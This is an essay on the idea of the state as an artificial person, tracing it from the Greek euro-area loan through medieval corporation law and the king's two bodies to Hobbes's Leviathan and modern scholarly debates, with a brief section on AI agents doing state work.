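# States as artificial persons, from Hobbes's Leviathan to artificial intelligence

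## What it means to call a state an artificial person

In law and political theory, an artificial person is something people create, such as a state, a company or a university, and treat as having its own acts, rights and debts. A natural person is an individual human being. European lawyers have described corporations as persons since the Middle Ages. Political theorists later extended the description to states, and some also called the state an agent with a will, or a machine built out of human beings.

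Calling a state an artificial person helps explain who owes a national debt. Greek public debt was 145.9% of gross domestic product in 2025, according to Skai.gr's *Reuters* report (2026). Greece itself owes this money to its creditors, and no individual Greek owes any of it.

### Who owes the Greek debt

Part of the debt goes back to a contract of 8 May 2010, which the Irish parliament printed as a schedule to the *Euro Area Loan Facility Act 2010*. Fourteen euro-area states and KfW, a German public bank, agreed to lend up to €80 billion. The contract names the borrower as "the Hellenic Republic", the official name of Greece. George Papaconstantinou, then minister of finance, signed for the borrower under the words "represented by", but took on no debt himself. Before the first payment, he had to send the European Commission a list of the people who could sign requests for money, with sample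 signatures. Under the contract, a signature from anyone on that list would "validly commit the Borrower".

The government in which Papaconstantinou served fell in November 2011. When the parties amended the contract in December 2012, in a text now attached to Ireland's *European Financial Stability Facility and Euro Area Loan Facility (Amendment) Act 2011*, the borrower was still the Hellenic Republic. Greece has changed government several times since then. Of the €52.9 billion that the lenders paid out, €26.3 billion was still outstanding in June 2026, according to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund. That month the ESM cleared the way for Greece to repay €6.94 billion early. By September the balance was €19.5 billion, and the government hoped to pay off the rest by 2029, according to topontiki.gr's *Reuters* report (2026). That balance is a little under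 €2,000 for each of Greece's roughly ten million inhabitants, but the lenders cannot bill any of them for a share.

In *A Genealogy of the State*, a history of how English-speaking writers have used the word "state", Skinner (2013) argues that when a government borrows, the debtor is the state, which is distinct from both rulers and ruled. The people as a body cannot be the debtor, because a large enough debt will exceed their means. Nor can the government that borrowed, because the debt remains after that government falls. The state lasts long enough to owe the money and eventually repay it. Skinner concludes that, under current contract law, such debts make sense only if the state is treated as a person.

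The first step of this argument is weaker than the second. A state gets most of its money from the people who live under it, so a debt beyond their means is probably beyond the state's means too. A better reason for ruling out the people as the debtor is that they keep changing, while the debt stays with whatever they leave or join. A Greek who emigrates and takes another nationality does not take a share of the debt with him, and a child born in Athens tomorrow will one day pay taxes towards it, although she was not alive when the money was borrowed.

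People have not always accepted that a state's debts stay with it when its rulers change. Aristotle discussed cities where, after a tyrant fell, the new democrats refused to honour his contracts on the ground that he, not the city, had made them. The French revolutionaries of 1789 set out to build a new state but decided to honour the old monarchy's debts. Both sides in such disputes can agree that a city or a state can owe money. They disagree about which acts of which rulers count as its acts, and about whether it is still the same state after a revolution.

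In E-IR's *Interview*, Sean Fleming, a political theorist who wrote *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020) about state responsibility, separates these issues into three questions: what distinguishes an act of state from a private act, what makes a state the same state over time, and who should bear the cost of what it owes. In the Greek case, the minister's signature bears on the first question and the borrower's unchanged name on the second. The cost falls on natural persons, since a state can pay only by taxing people, selling what it owns, cutting spending or borrowing again.

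Two more terms, representative and author, help describe how the debt arose. A representative speaks or acts in another's name, as Papaconstantinou did. An author gives a representative authority and must therefore accept what the representative does as his own. Both ideas come from *Leviathan* (1651) by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person as someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as another's. Shah (2026), in *Article Review*, quotes Hobbes's phrase that the author "owneth his words and actions", where "his" refers to the representative.

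It is harder to say who authorised the Greek debt. Greeks who could vote in 2009 had some part in authorising the government that borrowed, but a Greek born in 2012 authorised nobody. In *Dr Sean Fleming*, an interview with Wessels, Fleming discusses the same difficulty using the example of a Danish citizen. He answers that later citizens are authors "by fiction". One generation can authorise a government on behalf of the next, much as parents can appoint a legal representative for a child who is too young to appoint one. This creates only a presumption that the next generation should pay, and Fleming allows that people may later reject the fiction if past governments took too little account of their interests.

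That is a considerable concession, because for Skinner the decisive merit of treating the state as a person is that such a person can carry an obligation that no single generation could discharge. If Fleming is right, an obligation that lasts longer than a generation is provisional, and a lender who relies on the state's long life also depends on the consent of people not yet born.

### Attribution, agency and mechanism

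So far the word "person" has meant only that something can owe money. Writers on the state have used it, along with related words such as "agent" and "machine", to make three different claims:

- People can attribute acts and debts to the state.
- The state is an agent with goals of its own.
- The state works like a machine, whatever people fill its posts.

Each of these can be true when the other two are false, as some smaller cases show.

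Attribution means counting an act as belonging to a person who did not physically perform it. Suppose a storm breaks a ship's mast, and the captain, who cannot reach the owner, orders a new one on credit in a foreign port. Maritime law has traditionally allowed a captain to do this, and the owner then owes the shipyard, although he knows nothing about the order. The owner's state of mind makes no difference, and he could even be a small child who has just inherited the ship. Fleming gives a more extreme example in the interview with E-IR: Roman gods could buy and sell property through their legal representatives. Attribution needs only a rule about who may act for whom. International law has such a rule for states, under which the conduct of any state organ counts as conduct of the state. The ship case also doesn't resemble a machine, because the captain had a choice. A more cautious captain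 might have sailed home without a new mast, and the owner would have owed nothing.

An agent, as philosophers use the word, is anything that forms goals and beliefs and acts on them. (Lawyers often use "agent" for a representative, which is why the Bank of Greece appears in the loan contract as "Agent to the Borrower".) Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be an agent, but if any can, a committee set up by five neighbours to run a street festival is a fair candidate. The neighbours meet every month, keep minutes, collect prices, settle on a plan and revise it when the band drops out. The plan may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. Yet the committee cannot owe money, because English law does not treat an informal club as a person. If the stage hire goes unpaid, the supplier has to pursue the neighbours who placed the order. The committee is also not much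 like a machine, since two new members might change its goal, for example to running a chess tournament instead.

A thermostat is a mechanism, but it doesn't choose its goal and isn't responsible for what it does. In an old-fashioned one, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, until it touches a contact and completes a circuit that starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the boiler stops. An engineer can replace the strip, the contact and the boiler, and the room will stay at the same temperature if each new part does the job of the old one. Nobody holds the thermostat responsible for the gas bill. The householder chose to keep the room at twenty degrees, and the thermostat cannot reconsider that choice, even if one can describe it as wanting that temperature. Someone who calls the state a machine usually means something similar, that officials come and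 go, each does what the post requires, and the results hardly change.

The loan contract contains something of each. The minister's signature is a case of attribution. The calculation of interest comes close to pure mechanism. To set the rate, Commission staff look up Euribor, a published rate for lending between banks, on a particular Reuters screen at about 11 a.m. Brussels time. If that screen is blank they turn to another page, then to a different published rate plus a quarter of a percentage point, and in the last resort to what the lenders themselves pay to borrow. They then multiply the loan by the interest rate and by the number of days, and divide by 360. On a loan of €1 billion at 3% for 90 days, the interest is

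€1,000,000,000 × 0.03 × 90 ÷ 360 = €7,500,000,

whoever does the sum. Even the list of contacts at the end of the contract consists of posts and offices without personal names: a "Head of Unit" in Luxembourg, the "23rd Division" of the General Accounting Office in Athens.

The early repayment of 2026 was different because no formula required it. The loans were not due until 2029 and 2033 to 2035, and the ESM agreed to the repayment after the Greek government formally requested it. Somebody in Athens must have weighed the interest Greece would save against other uses of the money. For the purposes of the contract, it is correct to say that Greece decided to repay. The claim about agency is that Greece itself had the goal of repaying, over and above the goals of its ministers and their advisers, and the existence of the debt does not settle whether that is true.

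The distinction between attribution and agency affects what a state can demand and whether it can be punished. Fleming, who accepts attribution and rejects agency, told Wessels that if the state is a genuine moral agent, it may be able to demand freedom or respect as an individual can, even against its own members. He prefers to think of the state as a character in a play, which acts only through the actor who plays it. On this view, a state can owe compensation for a war, but punishing it makes no sense because it cannot feel the punishment. Fleming would leave punishment to the trials of individuals.

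By contrast, Skinner writes that in a genuine national crisis there is a strong case for saving the life of the person of the state first. The argument about debt, which appears in the same pages, cannot support that conclusion by itself, because a debtor may not have a life worth saving for its own sake. A dormant company with an unpaid invoice is an example. The case for emergency powers depends on Skinner's further premise that the safety of the state serves the common good of its people.

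### When the parts are not human

Nearly every writer in this tradition assumed that the parts of a state were human, even if ministers, soldiers, judges and clerks might behave like cogs. Few theorists saw a need to argue for this assumption, because only people could do the work.

AI systems now do some of the state's work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Calling it an agent does not settle whether it has goals of its own in the philosophers' sense. Given a goal in ordinary language, it can search for information, write and run software, draft documents and correct some of its own mistakes. Much of the office work in a ministry, such as checking figures and drafting replies, consists of tasks like these.

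There is some reason to think that old theories of the state apply to such systems. Fleming pointed out to E-IR that when a driverless car injures a pedestrian, it is hard to divide responsibility among the owner, the programmer and the manufacturer. It is hard for much the same reasons when hundreds of people in a state or a company together produce a result that none of them intended. This comparison likens a machine to a group of people. A further question is what each account of the state implies when the officials, soldiers and clerks who make up the state are AI systems.

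The Greek loan illustrates how the answers might differ. If software took over the interest calculation, Greece would owe the same sum. If the minister added an AI agent to the list of those who can sign for money, the lenders would want to know whether its signature bound Greece, and on whose authority. If AI agents also judged when to borrow and when to repay, it would no longer be obvious that a Greek had made the decisions attributed to Greece.

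## Medieval lawyers: fictional persons and the king's two bodies

An abbey in medieval Europe might hold the same fields for four hundred years, while generations of monks died and others took their place. Towns, guilds and cathedral chapters (the clergy who ran a cathedral) also owned land, borrowed money and went to court for longer than anyone lived. Their lawyers had to say who the owner was. If an abbey's fields belonged to the monks who first received them, those monks' heirs should have inherited them, but if the fields belonged to the current monks, it was hard to see why they could not divide the land among themselves and leave.

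Italian law teachers found most of an answer in the Digest, a collection of extracts from Roman jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. One of those jurists, Ulpian, had written in the early third century that money owed to a corporate body is not owed to its members, and that the members do not owe what the body owes. This held whether the members stayed the same, changed in part or changed completely. A body with only one member left could still sue and be sued under its old name. An earlier jurist, Gaius, wrote that an authorised association could have common property, a common chest and a representative, called a syndic, whose acts counted as the acts of all.

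These rules allowed a corporate body to act and owe debts without settling what kind of thing it was. The jurist Florentinus remarked that an inheritance nobody has yet claimed takes the place of a person, as a town does, but he did not develop the idea into a theory. *International criminal bodies* (2009), a history of speaking about groups as individuals, rejects the philosopher Peter French's claim that the Romans called every party to a lawsuit a person, because French cites no Roman text for it.

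### A person without a soul

Church courts punished sins as well as settling debts. Their gravest spiritual penalty was excommunication, which cut a sinner off from the sacraments. Church lawyers therefore also had to decide whether a judge could excommunicate a whole cathedral chapter if it sold a church office.

In about 1215, Johannes Teutonicus, who taught at Bologna, considered whether a corporation can do wrong while writing notes on Gratian's *Decretum*, the standard textbook of church law. One passage compares a diocese that deserts its bishop to an adulterous wife. Johannes reasoned that if a church can commit adultery, it can do wrong, and so can any corporation. He noted that this contradicted Ulpian, who had held that the people of a town, as a body, cannot commit fraud. He then turned to the penalty. A chapter remains the same chapter when all its canons die and others replace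 them. This continuity made corporations good owners of land, but Johannes thought it led to an absurd result if a judge excommunicated one. Unless the old canons had asked for absolution, the new ones would be excommunicated for something they had no part in.

Sinibaldo Fieschi, a professor of church law who became Pope Innocent IV in 1243, turned this opinion into a rule. On 21 April 1246 he forbade judges to excommunicate a corporation and told them to excommunicate only its guilty members. Simendic (2011), in *Hobbes on Persona, Personation, and Representation*, explains that Innocent thought a human being really is a person, while a group is only imagined to be one. Lawyers came to call such a group a *persona ficta*, a fictional person.

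Writers often credit Innocent with the remark that a corporation has no soul, but the wording quoted in *La tradición canónica sobre la responsabilidad penal de universitates y collegia* (Viejo-Ximénez, 2022) is by Guillaume Durand, a French church lawyer who died in 1296. Durand argued that because excommunication binds the soul and a corporation has none, a corporation can neither do wrong nor suffer punishment. This does not follow, because other penalties might still apply to a corporation, and it could be guilty even if none did. Viejo-Ximénez makes much the same objection to Johannes.

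Innocent's ruling protected members who had done nothing wrong, and anyone who joined later, from losing the sacraments over what others had done. But he allowed people to sue a corporation and make it pay for the wrongs of its governors. Church courts could also still place a community under interdict, an order that suspended church services for the guilty and the innocent together. Judges could no longer excommunicate the chapter itself, so if the canons who had sold the office were dead, or nobody could discover who had voted for the sale, a court could take money from the chapter but had nobody to excommunicate. Not all church lawyers accepted that a corporation was incapable of crime, and the church's penal law left open the possibility of corporate crime until 1983, as Viejo-Ximénez points out.

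### Bartolus and Baldus on peoples and kings

Bartolus of Sassoferrato, the most influential teacher of Roman law in the fourteenth century, asked whether a university is anything more than its scholars. He conceded to the philosophers that in reality it is not, since a whole does not differ from its parts. But the law treats the university, by a fiction, as one person distinct from its scholars. His evidence was again the replacement of members. A university remains the same when all its scholars leave and others arrive, and a people remains the same when everyone in it has died and others have succeeded them.

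This mattered for politics because many Italian cities governed themselves, although in theory they belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. Bartolus held that a city which in practice recognised no superior was its own emperor. The people held this power as a single person, but such a person could not speak or vote, so it needed representatives. Bartolus wrote that the city's council, whose members did the deliberating, represented "the mind of the people".

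His pupil Baldus de Ubaldis described a people as a collection of human beings gathered into one "mystical body", an abstraction that only the intellect can grasp. He applied the idea to kingdoms as well as cities. In a legal opinion on whether a king's promises bind his successor, he wrote that the commonwealth of a kingdom cannot die, and survives even when its kings have gone into exile.

Baldus also drew on a rule about offices. In the late twelfth century Pope Alexander III had ruled that a commission addressed to an abbot by title, without his name, passed to the next abbot. Later lawyers explained this with the maxim *dignitas non moritur*, "the office does not die". Baldus applied the same idea to kings. He thought a king was both a mortal man and a public person that exists only for the intellect. The public person principally acts, and the man is its instrument. On this view, a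 dead king's promise binds the next king for much the same reason that George Papaconstantinou's signature still binds Greece.

### The English version

By the fifteenth century, English judges were arguing about corporations in about as much detail, usually in cases of no political importance. In 1429 someone sued the town of Ipswich for trespass, along with one of its townsmen, J. Jabe, by name. Jabe's lawyer objected that this made Jabe a defendant twice. Most of the judges disagreed, holding that if the town lost, the damages would come only out of goods that the town owned in common. Seipp (2007), in *Formalism and Realism in Fifteenth-Century English Law*, a study of reports of such cases, notes that one judge pressed the others to recognize an exception when the king fined a town, since he could collect from the townspeople's own goods.

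Humfrey Starkey, a senior barrister, introduced the term "body politic" into the law reports in 1478 to distinguish such a body from a natural one. An abbot had sued over trees cut down in his predecessor's time, and the defendant replied that a personal claim dies with the person. Starkey answered that the abbot and his monks were a body politic, which could not die. At the time, the term meant an abbey, a college or a town, but not yet the realm of England.

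All these corporations had many members, but in the sixteenth century lawyers began to make a corporation out of one man, the "corporation sole". In the essays collected in *State, Trust and Corporation*, Maitland, a historian of English law, traces it to the parish parson. A donor could give land to a parson and his successors, but lawyers disagreed about who owned it between one parson's death and the next one's arrival. A bishop's land posed less difficulty because his cathedral chapter was always there to hold the title. Calling the parson a corporation seemed to give his land a permanent owner too. Edward Coke, the leading lawyer of the early seventeenth century, then classed the king as a corporation sole. He divided persons into natural and artificial, and artificial persons into corporations "aggregate of many" and corporations sole.

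Chief Justice Fineux had already stated the main objection to treating one man as a corporation in 1522. A corporation, he said, consists of a head and a body, and the king cannot make one out of a single man, because a single man is not permanent. Maitland agreed, noting that when a parson died, the title to his land was still in abeyance, as it had been before parsons were called corporations.

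The most famous English case concerned a lease granted by Edward VI, who became king at nine and died at fifteen. The land belonged to the Duchy of Lancaster, an estate that earlier kings had held as private property. An ordinary landowner under twenty-one could later cancel such a grant, but in 1561 the crown's lawyers argued that the king's lease was still valid because he had two bodies, one natural and one political. The natural body could be a child's. The lawyer Edmund Plowden, whose *Reports* appeared in 1571, described the political body as "a Body that cannot be seen or handled". It consisted of government and was never under age, and no weakness of the natural body could invalidate what the king did in his political body. When a king died, lawyers spoke of his "demise", meaning that the political body had passed from one natural body to another.

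The commentary in the University of Oregon's *Ernst Kantorowicz and the medieval political concept of the "King's Two Bodies"* finds two different ideas in Plowden. In one, the political body is an invisible thing that passes from king to king. In the other, it is a corporation of all the English, with the king as head and his subjects as members. The difference is considerable because only the second idea includes the subjects, but Plowden conflated the two. He also used the doctrine for political ends. Hutson argues in *On the knees of the body politic* that Plowden used it in a 1567 treatise on the succession to make England's disputed claim to be Scotland's overlord look like a timeless truth.

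In Calvin's Case (1608), English judges had to decide whether subjects owe allegiance to the king's natural body or to his political body. James VI of Scotland had become king of England in 1603, and Robert Calvin, a child born in Scotland after that date, claimed land in England. His opponents said that he was an alien and could not hold it. The judges decided for Calvin, holding that a subject owes allegiance to the king's natural person and that the same man was king in both countries. Coke, who reported the case, called the view that allegiance is due to the political body a "damnable and damned opinion". He objected so strongly because subjects who owe loyalty only to the office may conclude that they can remove a man who misuses it.

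Parliament came close to that conclusion in 1642. On 27 May, as civil war approached, the Lords and Commons declared that the king does justice through his courts and ministers, and that their judgments are the king's even if he personally forbids them. Parliament then raised an army in the king's name to fight Charles I. Its supporters also claimed to speak for the people. The pamphleteer Henry Parker argued, in Simendic's summary, that a whole people cannot meet and decide anything, so it has a single will only once Parliament has formed one. Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* partly as a reply to such arguments.

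The lawyers' doctrine could not settle the dispute between Charles I and Parliament in 1642. Both sides agreed that the king's public acts were those of his political body, but they disagreed about who could act for that body when Parliament opposed the man who wore the crown. Plowden's reports contain no answer to that question.

### Kantorowicz, Maitland and the critics

The historian Ernst Kantorowicz made the doctrine famous again in *The King's Two Bodies* (1957). He argued that lawyers took the language of theology, in which Christ has a human and a divine nature and the church is a mystical body, and applied it to kings through the idea of an office that never dies. He thought the English form of the doctrine allowed Parliament to fight Charles in the name of the king, and in 1649 to execute the man without irreparable harm to the kingship. The harm was still severe, since Parliament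 abolished the office of king within two months of the execution and it was not restored until 1660.

Specialists have questioned several steps in this account. Kantorowicz derived the English "body politic" from the church lawyers' idea of an office that never dies, but Seipp is not convinced, because English lawyers of the time usually made it much clearer when they were borrowing from church law. *The king's two bodies and the Crown a corporation sole* (2021) stresses that the legal doctrine is Elizabethan, not medieval, which Kantorowicz himself acknowledged. As the doctrine spread, lawyers gradually gave up an older and simpler idea of the Crown as a corporation of many people.

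Baldus presents a similar problem. Kantorowicz was most interested in the king's double nature as a man and an undying office. The historian Joseph Canning, who has studied Baldus's commentaries and opinions at length, gives more weight to the kingdom as a corporation. The opinion about royal promises supports Canning's emphasis, because a commonwealth that outlasts the exile of its kings can hardly be one of the king's bodies. On that reading, Baldus was closer to the modern idea of the state than Plowden was, although he wrote almost two centuries earlier.

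In *The Crown as Corporation*, Maitland (1901) called Plowden's talk of the king's two bodies metaphysical "nonsense" and joked that Coke had "parsonified" the king. His serious complaint was that the theory had no practical use. If the king never died, his courts should have carried on when one king succeeded another. Instead, lawsuits stopped and had to begin again, until Parliament removed such consequences one at a time. Army officers still needed new commissions when Victoria came to the throne in 1837.

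Sometimes the theory made matters worse. After the rebellion of 1715 the Crown took over the barony of Langley, whose tenants by custom paid a fee whenever their lord died. Their new lord was the king in his political capacity, who never died, so it was doubtful whether they would ever have to pay again. In 1738 Parliament had to pass an Act that treated the king as a private person for this purpose, so that the fees would fall due when he died.

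Maitland proposed returning to Fineux and the better half of Plowden, and treating the king as head of a corporation that included his subjects. English statutes had already used a similar idea for debts. The king was a poor credit risk, and an Act of 1786 named "the Publick" as owing the East India Company more than four million pounds.

Some modern lawyers view the old doctrine more favourably. Fortin (2023) suggests that it can help Canadian courts separate the office of the monarch from the rules about who inherits it, which matters when they decide how the constitution may be amended. *The Office of the Crown* (2018) also keeps the distinction between the king's two bodies but restates it as one between an office and its holder, which is roughly the distinction Alexander III started from.

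### Whose state of mind?

By the seventeenth century, lawyers could preserve a title or a debt through any number of deaths, and could make common property liable for what officials had done. None of this required a corporation to think. When a case depended on someone's state of mind, lawyers considered the minds of particular human beings. Ulpian had refused to let anyone sue a town for its own fraud, but he allowed a suit against the councillors who had committed the fraud, and thought the town should hand over whatever it had gained.

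It was not always clear whose state of mind counted as a corporation's. In a case of 1481 that Seipp describes, an abbot sued the city of Norwich for money it had promised him in a bond. The city's lawyers replied that the bond was void because the mayor had agreed to it under duress, while in prison. Others argued for the abbot that nobody can imprison a corporation, and that the mayor had not been in prison "as mayor". Counsel for Norwich answered that if the head is in prison, the rest of the body can do nothing. The judges disagreed, and the reports give no judgment. Those who favoured Norwich thought that the mayor's fear should count as the city's, without supposing that the city itself had been afraid.

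## Hobbes in 1651: the artificial man and the person by fiction

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, while in exile in Paris. Both sides in the civil war had claimed to act for the same body politic, and he wanted a theory of the state under which only one party could make that claim. He first described the state as a machine built like a man, and later in the book as a person whom someone else represents.

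### A machine made of men

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, opens the Introduction by defining life as "a motion of limbs" that begins in some main part inside the body. On that definition a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has an artificial life. The heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. God made the natural world by art, and people imitate him when they build an engine of this kind, which is an artificial animal. They can go further and make an artificial man, called a commonwealth or state, which is bigger and stronger than the natural men it protects. Hobbes then matched the parts:

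| In a man | In a commonwealth |
|---|---|
| Soul | Sovereignty |
| Joints | Magistrates and other officers |
| Nerves | Reward and punishment |
| Strength | The wealth of all the members |
| Memory | Counsellors |
| Reason and will | Equity and laws |
| Health | Concord |
| Sickness | Sedition |
| Death | Civil war |

Lawyers before Hobbes had usually made the king the head of the body politic. Because a head is only one part of a body, Parliament's supporters could suppose that the other parts had some power of their own. Hobbes made sovereignty the soul, which gives life and motion to every part. He also took care to write about sovereignty in general rather than any particular king. *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State* (Skinner, 1999) quotes the dedication of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes explains that he is speaking "not of the men" but of "the Seat of Power".

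Hobbes compares reward and punishment to nerves. A sovereign moves a magistrate to do his duty by giving him something to hope for or fear, whereas the spring in a watch just pushes a wheel. Hobbes saw less difference here than most readers would, because he thought sensations, thoughts and passions were themselves motions in the body. Still, a magistrate, unlike a wheel, may hope for more from a rebel than from the king, or fear hell more than prison.

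Hobbes added that man is both the "matter" of the commonwealth and its "artificer". Unlike a watchmaker, the people who make a commonwealth are also parts of what they make. This is why *Leviathan*, a book about the state, discusses sensation, imagination, speech and the passions in its first part, since these are properties of the material. Hobbes compared the covenants, or mutual promises, that create the commonwealth to God's words "Let us make man".

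It also gave Hobbes an unusual method of proof, in which readers test the theory by looking into themselves. This works, he argued, because desire, fear and hope are the same in everyone, even though people want different things. Whoever governs a nation must find in himself "not this, or that particular man; but mankind". Hobbes thought this kind of theory could not be demonstrated any other way.

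Hobbes's comparison of the state to a machine does not explain why subjects should pay for what the state does. A watch has no debts, and even if it did, its wheels would not be liable for them. To explain the subjects' liability, Hobbes needed a theory of representation.

### Actors and authors

In two earlier works, *The Elements of Law* (1640) and *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes had called a city a "civil person", whose will counts as the will of all its members. According to Skinner, neither work explains how to tell when one man's act counts as the city's, and the words "author" and "authority" play no part in the argument of either. Hobbes gave that explanation in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*.

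Hobbes's definition of a person in Leviathan includes anyone who represents the words or actions of another man, or even of a thing, "to whom they are attributed, whether truly or by fiction". He calls someone who speaks for himself a natural person and someone who speaks for another a "feigned" or "artificial" person. A modern lawyer would call a company the artificial person, but Hobbes seems here to give that name to the director who signs for it.

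Hobbes took his idea of a person from the theatre. The Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask, and he extended it to anyone who speaks for someone else, "as well in tribunals as theatres". He liked to quote Cicero, who said that he bore three persons at once, his own, his opponent's and the judge's. A natural person was someone who spoke for himself, but Skinner points out that Hobbes treated a father as the representative of his whole household, so for many purposes a servant was not a natural person. Servants made up about a fifth of the sane adult men in England.

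Hobbes explained authority by comparing actions with goods. Just as an owner has a right to his goods, an author has a right to do an action, and he can license a representative to do it for him. The representative's agreements bind the author only as far as the commission goes, and no agreement binds a person who is not its author.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to one of Hobbes's examples, in which a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger. The master loses as much money as if he had paid in person, but according to Feinberg he still did not act. Skinner answers that Hobbes can concede this, because his theory requires only the weaker claim that the master must accept the consequences as if he had acted.

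### The bridge and its overseer

The servant represents the man who authorised him. Hobbes noticed that a representative can also get his authority from someone other than the person or thing he represents. A rector, a master or an overseer can represent a church, a hospital or a bridge, but an inanimate thing cannot authorise anyone. The representative's authority to maintain it has to come from "those that are owners or governors of those things".

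Martell (2009), in *Hobbes on the Simulation of Collective Agency*, describes a case where a bridge needs new planks. The overseer agrees to buy them in the bridge's name. The bridge has agreed to nothing, but its owner has declared in advance that she will meet whatever obligations it would have if it could make agreements, so she tells her staff to pay the seller. The overseer is the representative and the owner is the author, and they call the bridge the buyer.

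The money need not be the owner's. In *De Homine* (1658), a Latin treatise, Hobbes wrote that even an inanimate thing can own goods and take legal action. London Bridge came close to this. Generations of Londoners had left land and houses for its upkeep, and officers called Bridgemasters spent the rents on repairs.

Suppose the man who orders the planks is an impostor whom the owner has never met. The owner owes nothing, and the timber merchant, who did not check, has dealt with the man "at his own peril". If the merchant asks for proof of authority and the man has none, the merchant may withdraw. If the merchant knew from the start that he would have only the man's word, the agreement stands, but it binds the impostor. Hobbes writes that feigned authority "obligeth the actor only, there being no author but himself". The euro-area lenders guarded against the same danger in 2010 by asking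 Athens for a list of names and sample signatures.

Hobbes's rule had a political use in 1651. If Parliament had no authority from the people when it raised an army in 1642, its members alone were responsible for going to war.

Hobbes also held that guardians can represent children and the insane, who can author nothing until they can reason. Even then, they become authors of what the guardian did only if they judge it reasonable. The officials who acted for pagan gods got their authority from the state, since in Hobbes's view the gods did not exist. He insisted that all these arrangements, including the bridge's, are impossible before there is a civil government, because without one nobody legally owns a bridge or has legal charge of a child.

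### Many authors, one representative

Unlike a bridge, a crowd has members who can each give authority, although the crowd as a whole cannot. In chapter 17, Hobbes used this to explain how a commonwealth begins. If ten settlers want a governor, each promises each of the others to give up his right to govern himself and to authorise everything the governor does, on condition that the other does the same. That makes 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 mutual promises and ten grants of authority to the governor. The governor promises nothing, so he cannot break the agreement.

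The settlers may disagree about everything else, but they are now one person, because one man speaks for them all. In Hobbes's words, "it is the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented", that makes the person one. He called a multitude united in this way a commonwealth, and he called the man or assembly that represents it the sovereign.

No country has ever held such a ceremony, and Hobbes wrote only that it is "as if every man should say to every man" the words of the covenant. In *Making Up and Making Real*, Brito Vieira argues that "as if" marks the covenant as an open fiction, meant to show subjects what they have committed themselves to. She thinks the fiction also helps make the state real, because people who believe that the covenant binds them will act as though it does. Hobbes allowed that a state can also begin by conquest, when each of the defeated submits to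 the victor. Skinner notes that Hobbes does not mention the person of the state when he discusses this case, an awkward omission given that William of Normandy had conquered England.

Hobbes used the covenant against an argument that Henry Parker had made for Parliament. Skinner explains in *The sovereign state* that Parker held a king to be greater than any one subject but less than all of them together. Hobbes replied that "all together" can mean two things. If it means the subjects taken one by one, Parker contradicts himself, because he has already admitted that the king is greater than each. If it means the people as one person, Parker is claiming that the king has less power than himself, because the king carries that person. Parker could reject the second point by denying that a people needs a king to become one person. Hobbes's case therefore depends on his claim that a multitude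 has no unity until it has a representative.

Modern readers are more troubled by Hobbes's conclusion that a subject who complains of injury from the sovereign is complaining of something he did himself, because every subject is the author of all that the sovereign does. Hobbes also held that the subject may not interfere, because he has handed over the right to govern himself. These two claims are hard to reconcile. A man who sells his horse can no longer tell the rider where to go, but he doesn't have to pay for the fences it breaks. If he sends a groom out on the horse instead, he may have to pay for the fences, but he can call the groom back. Hobbes made his subjects liable like the employer but gave them no more control than the seller. He could reply that they had agreed to this, but then his argument depends on the unlimited terms of this particular covenant, not on what it means to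 authorise someone.

The sovereign can also be an assembly, whose will Hobbes thought was settled by subtracting votes. If three members vote no and two vote yes, two of the noes cancel the yeses, leaving one uncontradicted no as the voice of all five. An evenly divided assembly is often "mute", but sometimes a tie decides the matter, as when a court fails to condemn a prisoner and so acquits him. Hobbes considered an assembly unfit to govern, especially in wartime, if every member has a veto. Skinner observes that Hobbes never explained who represents the assembly itself. By Hobbes's own principles, an assembly is also a multitude, so it should need a representative before it can be one person.

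### What kind of person is the state?

Hobbes called the commonwealth "one person" but did not place it in his own classification of persons. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, points out that Hobbes compared it in *Leviathan* to an artificial man and an artificial God, but never to an artificial or fictitious person. Scholars have had to infer which kind of person it is from a few sentences.

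Skinner's answer in 1999 began with an ambiguous pronoun. Hobbes wrote that when someone's words and actions represent those of another, "then is he" an artificial person, and "he" could be either the representative or the one represented. The next page of chapter 16 supports the representative, but Skinner chose the one represented, since otherwise the sovereign would be an artificial person and the state would not. He relied on *De Homine*, where Hobbes defined a person as someone to whom people attribute words and actions. Skinner also cites the Latin edition of *Leviathan* (1668), but it seems to support his reading less, because there Hobbes defined a person as someone who acts, in his own name or another's.

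Skinner then called the state a "purely artificial person", meaning one that can have a representative but cannot authorise one. He put bridges, hospitals and young children in the same class. The authority to represent the state comes from the members of the multitude, who have a right over it because they created it, much as Hobbes thought a mother had a right over her newborn child.

According to Skinner, people attribute the sovereign's acts to the state "truly", since the state really has a new law when the sovereign makes one. He kept "by fiction" for characters on the stage, such as Agamemnon, because nobody has really ordered a sacrifice when an actor playing Agamemnon orders one. But Hobbes introduced the bridge, the hospital and the church as things that can be "represented by fiction", which is a difficulty for Skinner's reading. Skinner called the phrase misleading and pointed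 out that Hobbes dropped it in 1668, when he wrote instead that few things are incapable of being persons.

Runciman (2000), in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?*, replied that the state is a person by fiction. He took "truly" to cover cases where the represented party has itself authorised its representative, and "by fiction" to cover cases where it cannot. A state cannot act until it has a sovereign, so it cannot have authorised the sovereign and, like the bridge, is a person by fiction. Runciman held that such a person can still exist in the real world. For example, the contract the overseer makes for the bridge is real, even though the bridge never agreed to it.

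This fits the wording of chapter 16 better. It also removes Skinner's objection to the word "fiction", that it seemed to make the state's acts imaginary. Skinner changed his mind, as Brito Vieira records, and analysed Hobbes's state as a "person by fiction" in *Thomas Hobbes and the idea of the State* (2014), a lecture at Queen Mary University of London.

Hobbes's statement that nobody can represent a bridge before there is a civil government is a problem for both versions. If the state were a person of the same sort, a state would have to exist before one could be created. A defender can reply that the bridge needs a government only because its owner's rights depend on law, whereas people have the right to govern themselves without any law. Hobbes did not make this distinction himself, though it is reasonable.

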